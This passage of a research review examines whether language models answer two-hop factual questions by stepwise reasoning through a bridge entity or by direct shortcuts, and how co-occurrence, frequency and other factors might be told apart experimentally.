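| Single process | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the bridge alone adds 2.5, Johansson's direct association with the country alone adds 1.0, and the two together add another 2.5. Removing either one also removes the joint 2.5, so the separate drops (5.0 and 3.5) sum to more than the total of 6.0. Backup components would make the drops smaller, so a single process with backups could look like two parallel routes.

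If a model uses both routes on every query, checking only whether the answer changes can make it look as if the model picks one route per query. Blocking the bridge will change some answers and not others, depending on how much the direct link contributes. When researchers blocked attention to the bridge, models lost 40–48% of their correct answers, which could happen whether models pick one route or use both.

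### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known evidence for parallel routes comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable replacement for the model's MLPs. It has 30 million features, many of which each respond to one recognisable concept. They then drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the active features influenced each other and the output on this prompt.

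In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together promote "Austin". But Dallas features also have direct positive connections to Austin features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that genuine two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" shortcut reasoning.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports a test of the Texas step in the original model. Suppressing the Texas features and activating California features from a similar prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so any direct link from Dallas to Austin was available, but it wasn't strong enough to keep the answer "Austin".

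The swap result is strong evidence that the model used the state. It doesn't measure the direct link, though, because the swap promotes a rival answer. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, but this doesn't separate the routes either, since both start from Dallas. The only evidence for the direct link is the graph, which describes the replacement model. A Dallas feature might also encode that the city is in Texas, in which case the "direct" connection would include part of the step through Texas.

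Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. But the Dallas result has held up in other models. In a later collaboration between several organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report both the Texas step and direct paths from Dallas to Austin in Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a replacement model. They found small sets of neurons that encode the step from city to state, and could change the model's answer by steering them.

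The Dallas query is typical, at least among questions about capitals. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) covers 100 such queries, half with a US state as the bridge and half with a country. An automatic pipeline found a group of bridge features in 97 of the graphs, and human reviewers found bridge features in two more. If the model used only one route per query, and sometimes used the shortcut, we'd expect more graphs without bridge features. The graphs leave out features with little influence on the output, so they are stronger evidence than a logit-lens reading that the model uses the bridge. They are still weaker evidence than an intervention would be.

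Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways to the output on almost every prompt they studied. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "basketball" partly through features for Jordan and partly through a general pathway for naming a sport, which the word "sport" triggered. That general pathway resembles a relation-object shortcut, and it was active even though the model also had the specific fact.

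### Memorised answers that need the bridge

If memorising an answer means storing a direct link to it from the head entity, removing the bridge entity shouldn't change the answer. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a small eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on facts about invented people.

One example question is "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen. The training data contained all the single facts and 6,400 two-hop questions with answers, but the researchers replaced 5% of the answers with random names. If the training data gives another name instead of Helen, the model can't get that name by combining the facts, so it has to memorise it.

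The model learned nearly all the training answers, including the false ones, and still answered new questions almost perfectly. Early in training, it gave the true answers even to the mislabelled questions, and it memorised the false answers only later. After that, a simple classifier reading the hidden states at layer 5 could still recover the true answer to more than 30% of the mislabelled questions, compared with 5% by chance. So the model often still computed something like "Helen" while it gave another name, which is evidence against selection.

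Du and colleagues then removed the bridge by training classifiers to identify Drew from a hidden state, deleting the directions those classifiers relied on, and repeating this until the classifiers were less than 10% accurate. This substantially lowered the probability of the memorised answers, especially at layer 2, though it did more damage to true answers on new questions.

Disabling the attention heads that read Adam's name or either relation also severely damaged ordinary two-hop reasoning and did milder damage to memorised answers. The model seems to have tied each memorised answer to several clues, including the bridge.

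So a model might not retrieve a memorised answer directly. It could learn the association between Johansson and the United States from repeated text and still rely partly on the bridge, 1984, to retrieve it. A high co-occurrence count would then show that the model had a chance to memorise the answer, but not that it could retrieve the answer without the bridge.

The result also shows a weakness in testing for the stepwise route by removing the bridge. The false answer depends on Drew but not on Drew's crush on Helen, so the model uses the bridge without doing the second lookup. Swapping the bridge is more informative. If the researchers replaced Drew with another mentor, a model doing the second lookup should name that person's crush, while a memorised answer should only become less likely. The change from Austin to Sacramento is therefore better evidence of a second lookup than a fall in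 Austin's probability would be.

It's unclear how far this carries over to pretrained models. In Du and colleagues' data, 95% of the two-hop answers followed from combining facts, and the model learned to combine them before it memorised the exceptions. They note that other networks memorise first. If a pretrained model learns to link Johansson to the United States before it can use 1984 as the intermediate step, it can't build that link on a stepwise computation.

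### Sorting answers by the facts recalled

*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* seems to support selection, because it sorts correct answers into multi-hop reasoning, where the neurons for both facts are active, and shortcuts, where the neurons for at least one fact are not. The table shows the percentage of correct answers it counted as shortcuts.

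| Model | No written steps | Chain of thought, no examples | Chain of thought, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 44.3 | 29.2 | 8.8 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 39.5 | 35.7 | 11.0 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 28.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |

The questions were about 500 of the most-viewed entities in Wikidata, so the shares could differ for obscure ones.

A threshold will produce two groups even if the underlying activity varies smoothly. On average, the neurons were only 8–13% less active on two-hop questions than on single-hop ones, and a slightly different threshold could change the shares considerably.

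In most of the shortcuts, the neurons for the second fact were active and those for the first were not. Cases where neither set was active were very rare. One of the study's questions asks who chairs the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice. The first fact is that General Motors makes the car, and the second is that Mary Barra chairs General Motors. A direct link from the car to Barra would need neither fact, which suggests that such links are rare. The study may have missed some, though, because the second fact's neurons were chosen for making "Mary Barra" more likely and may be active whenever the model is about to give that name, whichever route it used.

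The researchers also set the neurons to zero on questions the models had answered correctly. In Mistral 7B, zeroing the first fact's neurons made 32% of those answers wrong, zeroing the second fact's made 47% wrong, and zeroing both made 77% wrong. Zeroing random neurons changed 9% of them.

These figures and the sorting fit awkwardly with the idea that the model selects one route per query. About 56% of Mistral's correct answers counted as multi-hop reasoning, but only 32% depended on the first fact's neurons. So at least 23% of the correct answers seemed to use both facts but stayed correct without those neurons. A direct link running in parallel could explain this if it was strong enough to produce the answer alone. Another copy of the first fact, in neurons that the researchers left alone, could also explain it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models could still answer some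 multi-hop questions after losing first-hop knowledge.

### Different neurons, same effect

If each route had its own mechanism, we might expect a definite set of neurons for each. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tests how definite such sets are. One of its questions is "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The bridge is Simba and the answer is Scar.

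For each question, the study selected 12 neurons and replaced their values at the last token with their values from the first-hop question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model favour the bridge (the answer to the first-hop question) over the right answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons did so in none.

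The study then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In Qwen3-1.7B, four neurons were enough to change Scar to Simba. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each make the model favour the bridge.

This happened mostly when the model wasn't confident. Separate subsets worked in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led the bridge by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. The cut-off of 4 was chosen after some results were known, so the pattern needs confirming. It makes sense, though, because there are more ways to overturn a small lead.

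The neurons' effects were also close to additive. Summing their individual effects and reducing the total by about a fifth predicted the effects of the subsets well (R² between 0.84 and 0.90). In the Lion King case, the effect grew smoothly with the number of neurons. If a few neurons acted as a switch between routes, we'd expect a sudden jump when a subset included them.

That is some evidence against a switch, but only at the last token, because the study changed no other position. The experiment also pushes the model towards answering with the bridge. It doesn't measure a direct link from *The Lion King* to Scar, and two separate subsets that both produce "Simba" aren't two routes.

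Much of the effect wasn't specific to the bridge, either. Using values from an unrelated two-hop question still reduced the right answer's lead by 85–92%, about half the reduction from the matching first-hop question. In another test on simple capital questions, zeroing 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B cut the right answer's lead by 27%, but giving them values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The lead depended on those neurons being active, but they apparently held no information specific to the question. A researcher who zeroed neurons like these in a two-hop query could easily mistake a general disruption for the loss of the bridge.

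### What a mix can mean

For questions about capitals, the two routes seem to contribute in parallel, and strict selection of one route looks unlikely. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B both show a path through Texas and a direct path on the same kind of prompt, and the bridge has some influence in nearly every capital query examined. Strict selection remains possible for other questions, such as the birth year of a film's director, where near-bimodal logit-lens readings suggest that the bridge is often absent.

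It's harder to tell whether the parallel contributions are separate routes or parts of one process. Du and colleagues' results show that memorisation and stepwise reasoning can share the bridge, but only in a small model trained on artificial data. Liu and colleagues' formula adds a stepwise path to a direct one, so their account can look much like parallel routes. The main difference between separate routes and a single process is whether one path can change without affecting the other. No published study appears to have tested this in a pretrained model by removing the bridge, the direct link and then both.

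A single percentage for the mix makes sense only if the two contributions are separate. If the routes in the Johansson example are parallel, the bridge contributes 4.0 of the 6.0 logits, or 67%, whether or not the direct link is present. If they are a single process, the bridge's share depends on which is removed first. Removing the bridge first lowers the lead by 5.0, or 83%, while removing the direct link first leaves 2.5 for the bridge, or 42%. The two figures differ because 2.5 logits of the lead require both the bridge and the direct link.

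Reporting the share of queries that a model answers by shortcut, such as 44% of the questions Mistral 7B gets right, assumes that each answer came from one route. If both routes usually contribute, it would be more accurate to report how much the bridge contributes on each query and how widely that varies.

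## Whether the candidate factors can be told apart

Scarlett Johansson's fame could affect whether a model takes a shortcut in several ways. A frequently mentioned name appears with "United States" in more documents, partly by chance. A model trained on more text about Johansson may also retrieve her birth year, 1984, at an earlier layer and represent the relevant facts more regularly. If a model takes a shortcut for Johansson but not for an obscure person born in the same year, any of these differences could be the reason. Comparing models of different sizes raises a similar problem, because larger models have usually been trained on more text.

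Some of this overlap appears in real data. Merullo and colleagues linked the success of their linear formula to both frequency and co-occurrence. Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between how often a country appears in OLMo 2's training data and the country's area (both on a log scale), so the more frequently named country is often the larger one.

### Holding one factor fixed

The usual statistical remedy is a partial correlation, which measures how strongly one factor goes with the outcome when another is held fixed. Here is an example with invented figures. Across a set of two-hop queries, shortcut use (s) correlates 0.6 with head-answer co-occurrence (c) and 0.5 with the head's frequency (f), while co-occurrence and frequency correlate 0.8 with each other. The partial correlation for co-occurrence is

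r(s, c | f) = (r_sc − r_sf × r_cf) / √[(1 − r_sf²)(1 − r_cf²)]

= (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8) / √(0.75 × 0.36) ≈ 0.38

Exchanging c and f gives the figure for frequency:

r(s, f | c) = (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.8) / √(0.64 × 0.36) ≈ 0.04

Frequency looked almost as important as co-occurrence, but its apparent effect nearly vanishes once co-occurrence is held fixed.

This works only if the counts are accurate. Suppose the figures above describe the true counts, but 40% of the variation in the measured co-occurrence counts is random error (a reliability of 0.6). The error multiplies every correlation with co-occurrence by √0.6, or about 0.77. Shortcut use then correlates 0.46 with measured co-occurrence, and frequency correlates 0.62 with it. The partial correlations with shortcut use become about 0.23 for co-occurrence and 0.31 for frequency. The measurement error alone would lead a researcher to conclude that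 frequency matters more.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. The two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat only reduced it to 0.33. With a larger sample, researchers are more likely to mistake the leftover correlation for a direct link, because even a small one becomes statistically significant.

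Co-occurrence counts can be very noisy. Gottesman and colleagues checked how often a text search for an entity's name found passages about that entity. A case-sensitive search for the main name was right 84% of the time. When the search ignored case and included other names, this fell to 27%, since a search for "Buffalo" finds the city, the football team and the animal. This error probably inflates some counts more than others, which would affect a correlation of logarithms. Inflating every count by the same factor wouldn't change the correlation, so the percentages can't be treated as reliabilities.

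Even with perfect counts, the causes would remain uncertain. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that the same correlations can fit a model in which the control variable is a confounder and one in which it is a mediator, a step through which the other factor works. Frequency probably does work partly through co-occurrence, since a person who is mentioned more often will appear in more documents with any given country. In the invented example, co-occurrence would then carry about 0.44 of the 0.5 correlation between frequency and shortcut use, leaving 0.06 that doesn't depend on it. Making an obscure person famous would lead to many more shortcuts, even though the partial correlation between frequency and shortcut use is 0.04.

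The layer at which the model resolves the bridge raises the same difficulty. If fame makes 1984 available at an earlier layer, and this helps the model work step by step, controlling for the layer would hide a real effect of fame.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, make such assumptions explicit by drawing a graph of what causes what. The graph determines which variables Z they need to control for when estimating the effect of X on Y:

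P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over all values z

In other words, they compared cases that share the same value of Z, then averaged the results, weighted by how common each value is. They applied this to 32 models completing single facts, such as where Barack Obama was born. They estimated that the models were influenced both by the object that most often appears with the subject and by the object that most often appears with the wording of the question. These two influences resemble the subject-object and relation-object shortcuts. But the graph has no variable for how often an entity appears overall, so the estimates can't separate the effect of co-occurrence from that of fame.

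### Editing the training data

Changing the training data directly can avoid many of these problems. Retraining a large model from scratch is too expensive for most researchers, so Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (*Rewriting History*, 2025) go back to an early checkpoint of OLMo 2, edit the next batch of documents and resume training.

They chose single facts that the 1B or 7B model had just learned, meaning it had answered wrongly at every earlier checkpoint and then correctly at every checkpoint up to a set later point. To suppress learning, they replaced documents in the batch just before the model learned the facts. To promote it, they took facts the model would learn one batch later and moved the relevant documents forward. They ran each condition five times because results varied slightly between runs even with identical data.

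| Edit | Share of documents replaced | Accuracy on the chosen facts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove documents that mention both entities | 0.5–4.7% | Fell, but stayed 31–67 points above always giving the most common answer |
| Remove documents that mention either entity | 17.3–43.7% | Learning completely suppressed |
| Bring forward documents that mention both | 1.3–9.9% | Rose, but not to 100% |

Accuracy on other facts barely changed. So co-occurrence helps a model learn a fact, and this is much stronger evidence than a correlation. But removing co-occurrences from the latest batch left most of the learning intact. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the remaining learning may come from earlier batches, or from chains of facts that connect the two entities across documents.

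These edits still don't separate co-occurrence from frequency. Removing a document that mentions both France and Paris also removes a mention of each, and removing every mention of either removes every co-occurrence. A useful control would remove the same number of mentions from documents that name only one of the two.

Shared documents also don't always state the fact. Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 judge samples of the documents they had matched to questions, and it found enough information to answer in 10–61% of cases, depending on the dataset and search method. The rest may teach the model an association between the entities without teaching it the fact, and such training might produce a shortcut.

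The replacement documents nearly always had exactly as many tokens as the originals, but they were about different subjects. Chan and colleagues had a similar problem when they evened out how often countries appeared, which could mean replacing text about American politics with text about tropical fruit in Madagascar. Smaller edits change less of the content than replacing whole documents does. In another experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues changed only the gender of pronouns in documents that mention certain professions, and this reduced the model's gender bias.

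For the Johansson question, deleting documents that mention both Johansson and the United States could also delete statements of her birth year or of which country hosted the 1984 Games. Accuracy might then fall because the model could no longer answer one of the single-fact questions. It would be better to split these documents so that the two names end up in separate training sequences, which would keep every mention of both entities and change only their co-occurrence. The researchers would still have to check that the model could answer both single-fact questions.

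Researchers can manipulate experience with the bridge more easily in two-hop experiments, because they can train small models from scratch and decide which facts appear in combination. Karmim and colleagues did this with invented people. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) changes only the training data of GPT-2-like models and adds no two-hop questions about the facts the models are meant to combine. It then uses ablations to find which parts of the change are associated with success on those facts.

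### Tracing each mention to a checkpoint

LMEnt, the set of models and labelled Wikipedia text from Gottesman and colleagues, makes the counts more trustworthy. It labels about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities, using context to tell whether "Buffalo" means the team or the city. In the same check that showed the text searches were noisy, retrieval with these labels was right at least 97% of the time.

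The text comes with 12 models of 170 million, 600 million or 1 billion parameters, and about 4,000 checkpoints from their training. Researchers can look up the training steps at which a model read about an entity, then compare the checkpoints from before and after those steps.

On single-fact questions, the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer tracked the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy better than the number that mention either one, and better than Wikipedia page views, a common measure of popularity. This suggests that co-occurrence isn't just a stand-in for popularity, at least for single facts, where a shared passage often states the fact. But in a two-hop query, the head and answer can share many passages that don't state how they are connected.

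The effect of co-occurrence also varied with model size. Gottesman and colleagues compared models of different sizes that had all learned from the same text, so differences in data couldn't explain differences between sizes. Larger models did better on facts whose two entities appeared together in at least 100 passages, but hardly better on facts whose entities appeared together less often. Researchers who pool models of different sizes could therefore mistake part of the effect of scale for an effect of co-occurrence, or the reverse.

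Between checkpoints 20,000 steps apart, the 1-billion-parameter model learned more of the facts that appeared often in that interval but also forgot more of them, which the final count doesn't capture. For very common pairs, the model also did better when the training text named both entities outright in a larger share of the steps, instead of using a pronoun or another name. These are correlations, since Gottesman and colleagues didn't edit the text.

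The LMEnt models probably answer too few single-fact questions correctly for a two-hop study. The labelling method would be more useful on the training data of a larger open model.

### Crossing co-occurrence with bridge frequency

Separating the factors on two-hop queries requires queries in which they don't vary together. The Olympics question provides a convenient set because the United States has hosted the Games in several years. Both 1984 and 1904 lead to the same answer, but 1904 is presumably much rarer in the training data.

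| | Common bridge (1984) | Rare bridge (1904) |
|---|---|---|
| Head often appears with the United States | Scarlett Johansson | J. Robert Oppenheimer |
| Head seldom appears with the United States | Fernando Torres | Pablo Neruda |

All four cells use the same relations, so a difference in geometry between tasks can't explain the result. They also have the same answer, so its frequency and how easy it is to guess don't vary. Researchers would then choose heads with similar overall frequencies and confirm that the model knows every birth year and host.

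A full study would need many more answers and relations, or its results would apply only to the United States. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* has a sensible rule for building such sets. Each pair of relations must have at least ten different answers, and no answer may account for more than 20% of the queries. This limits how often a model can be right by guessing from the relations alone.

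The model should have public training data and be good enough at two-hop questions, which makes OLMo 2 32B a better candidate than the older OLMo 7B. Counting terms in the training data is feasible, since Merullo and colleagues searched about 2 trillion tokens for 10,000 terms in roughly a day on 900 processors.

Researchers could measure which route the model takes on each query by removing the bridge and recording how far the United States' lead over South Korea drops. They could remove it by replacing the hidden state that carries it with an average over people born in many different years, which should delete the particular year but keep the general form of a birth year. They could then repeat the replacement with an average over people of many nationalities born in 1988. If the model looks up the host from the year, its answer should move towards South Korea.

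If co-occurrence only adds a direct link, the remaining lead will grow and the drop will stay the same. If the direct link also keeps the model from developing the stepwise route, the remaining lead will still grow, but the drop should shrink.

Here are some invented results for the drop, in logits:

| | Common bridge | Rare bridge |
|---|---|---|
| High co-occurrence | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Low co-occurrence | 5.0 | 3.0 |

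High co-occurrence lowers the bridge's contribution by 2.0, whether or not the bridge is common. Suppose a researcher samples queries without controlling for how common the bridge is, and 80% of the high co-occurrence queries have a common bridge but only 20% of the low co-occurrence ones do. The average contribution is then 2.6 for high co-occurrence queries and 3.4 for low, a difference of only 0.8. Common bridges contribute more, so they raise the high co-occurrence average more than the low one and hide more than half of the effect of co-occurrence.

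Filling the cells would be the hard part. If co-occurrence and bridge frequency correlate at 0.8 and both follow a bell curve on a log scale, splitting each at its median puts only about 10% of the queries in each of the two cells where one factor is high and the other is low. Researchers would have to start with far more queries than they planned to use.

Even a well-matched design compares people who differ in other ways. Oppenheimer and Neruda, for example, appear in different kinds of text. Researchers could solve this by inventing people, randomly assigning each one a birth year, a number of mentions and a number of documents shared with the United States, and adding text about them to a late stage of training. Balesni and colleagues have shown that a model can sometimes combine an invented first fact with a real second one. If the drop differed between invented people with high and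 low co-occurrence, the difference would be hard to attribute to anything else. However, a few weeks' worth of added text may not produce the same links as years of ordinary web pages.

Researchers could use the same queries to test the effects of a delayed bridge and of model size.

### What studies have measured so far

The table below covers two-hop queries. In a causal test, researchers changed the factor itself. The last column shows whether the factor explains why a model takes different routes on queries of the same kind, such as two Olympics questions. "Unmeasured" means that there appears to be no published result for that cell.

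| Factor | Effect on accuracy | Effect on a measured route | Causal test | Variation within one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-answer co-occurrence | About three times higher without filters for shared documents and guesses | Neuron overlap about half a point lower for frequent pairs | Unmeasured (single facts only) | Unmeasured |
| Entity frequency | Unmeasured (other kinds of question only) | Unmeasured | Unmeasured (comparisons only) | Unmeasured |
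| Experience with the bridge | Large, in small models | Use of the bridge rose with accuracy in one small model | Yes, by controlling the training data | Unmeasured |
| Representation geometry | Weak across tasks (r² of 0.05–0.20) | Strong across tasks (r² of 0.61–0.75) | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| Layer at which the bridge resolves | Later in wrong answers in four of six models | Unmeasured | Accuracy only, by inserting the bridge at different layers | Unmeasured |
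| Model scale | Small gains on SOCRATES, larger ones without its filters | First hop slightly stronger and second hop no stronger in LLaMA-2 | Unmeasured (single facts and facts in the prompt only) | Unmeasured |

Geometry is the factor most closely linked to a measured route, but the route was measured with the logit lens, and nobody has changed the geometry to see whether the route changes too. Experience with the bridge has the best causal evidence, though most of it concerns accuracy in small models, and some of it may reflect memorised answers.

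The empty last column is the most serious gap for predicting what a model will do on a given query. Researchers may be able to fill the geometry cell without a new experiment, by using the data and code that Khandelwal and Pavlick have released to compare individual examples.
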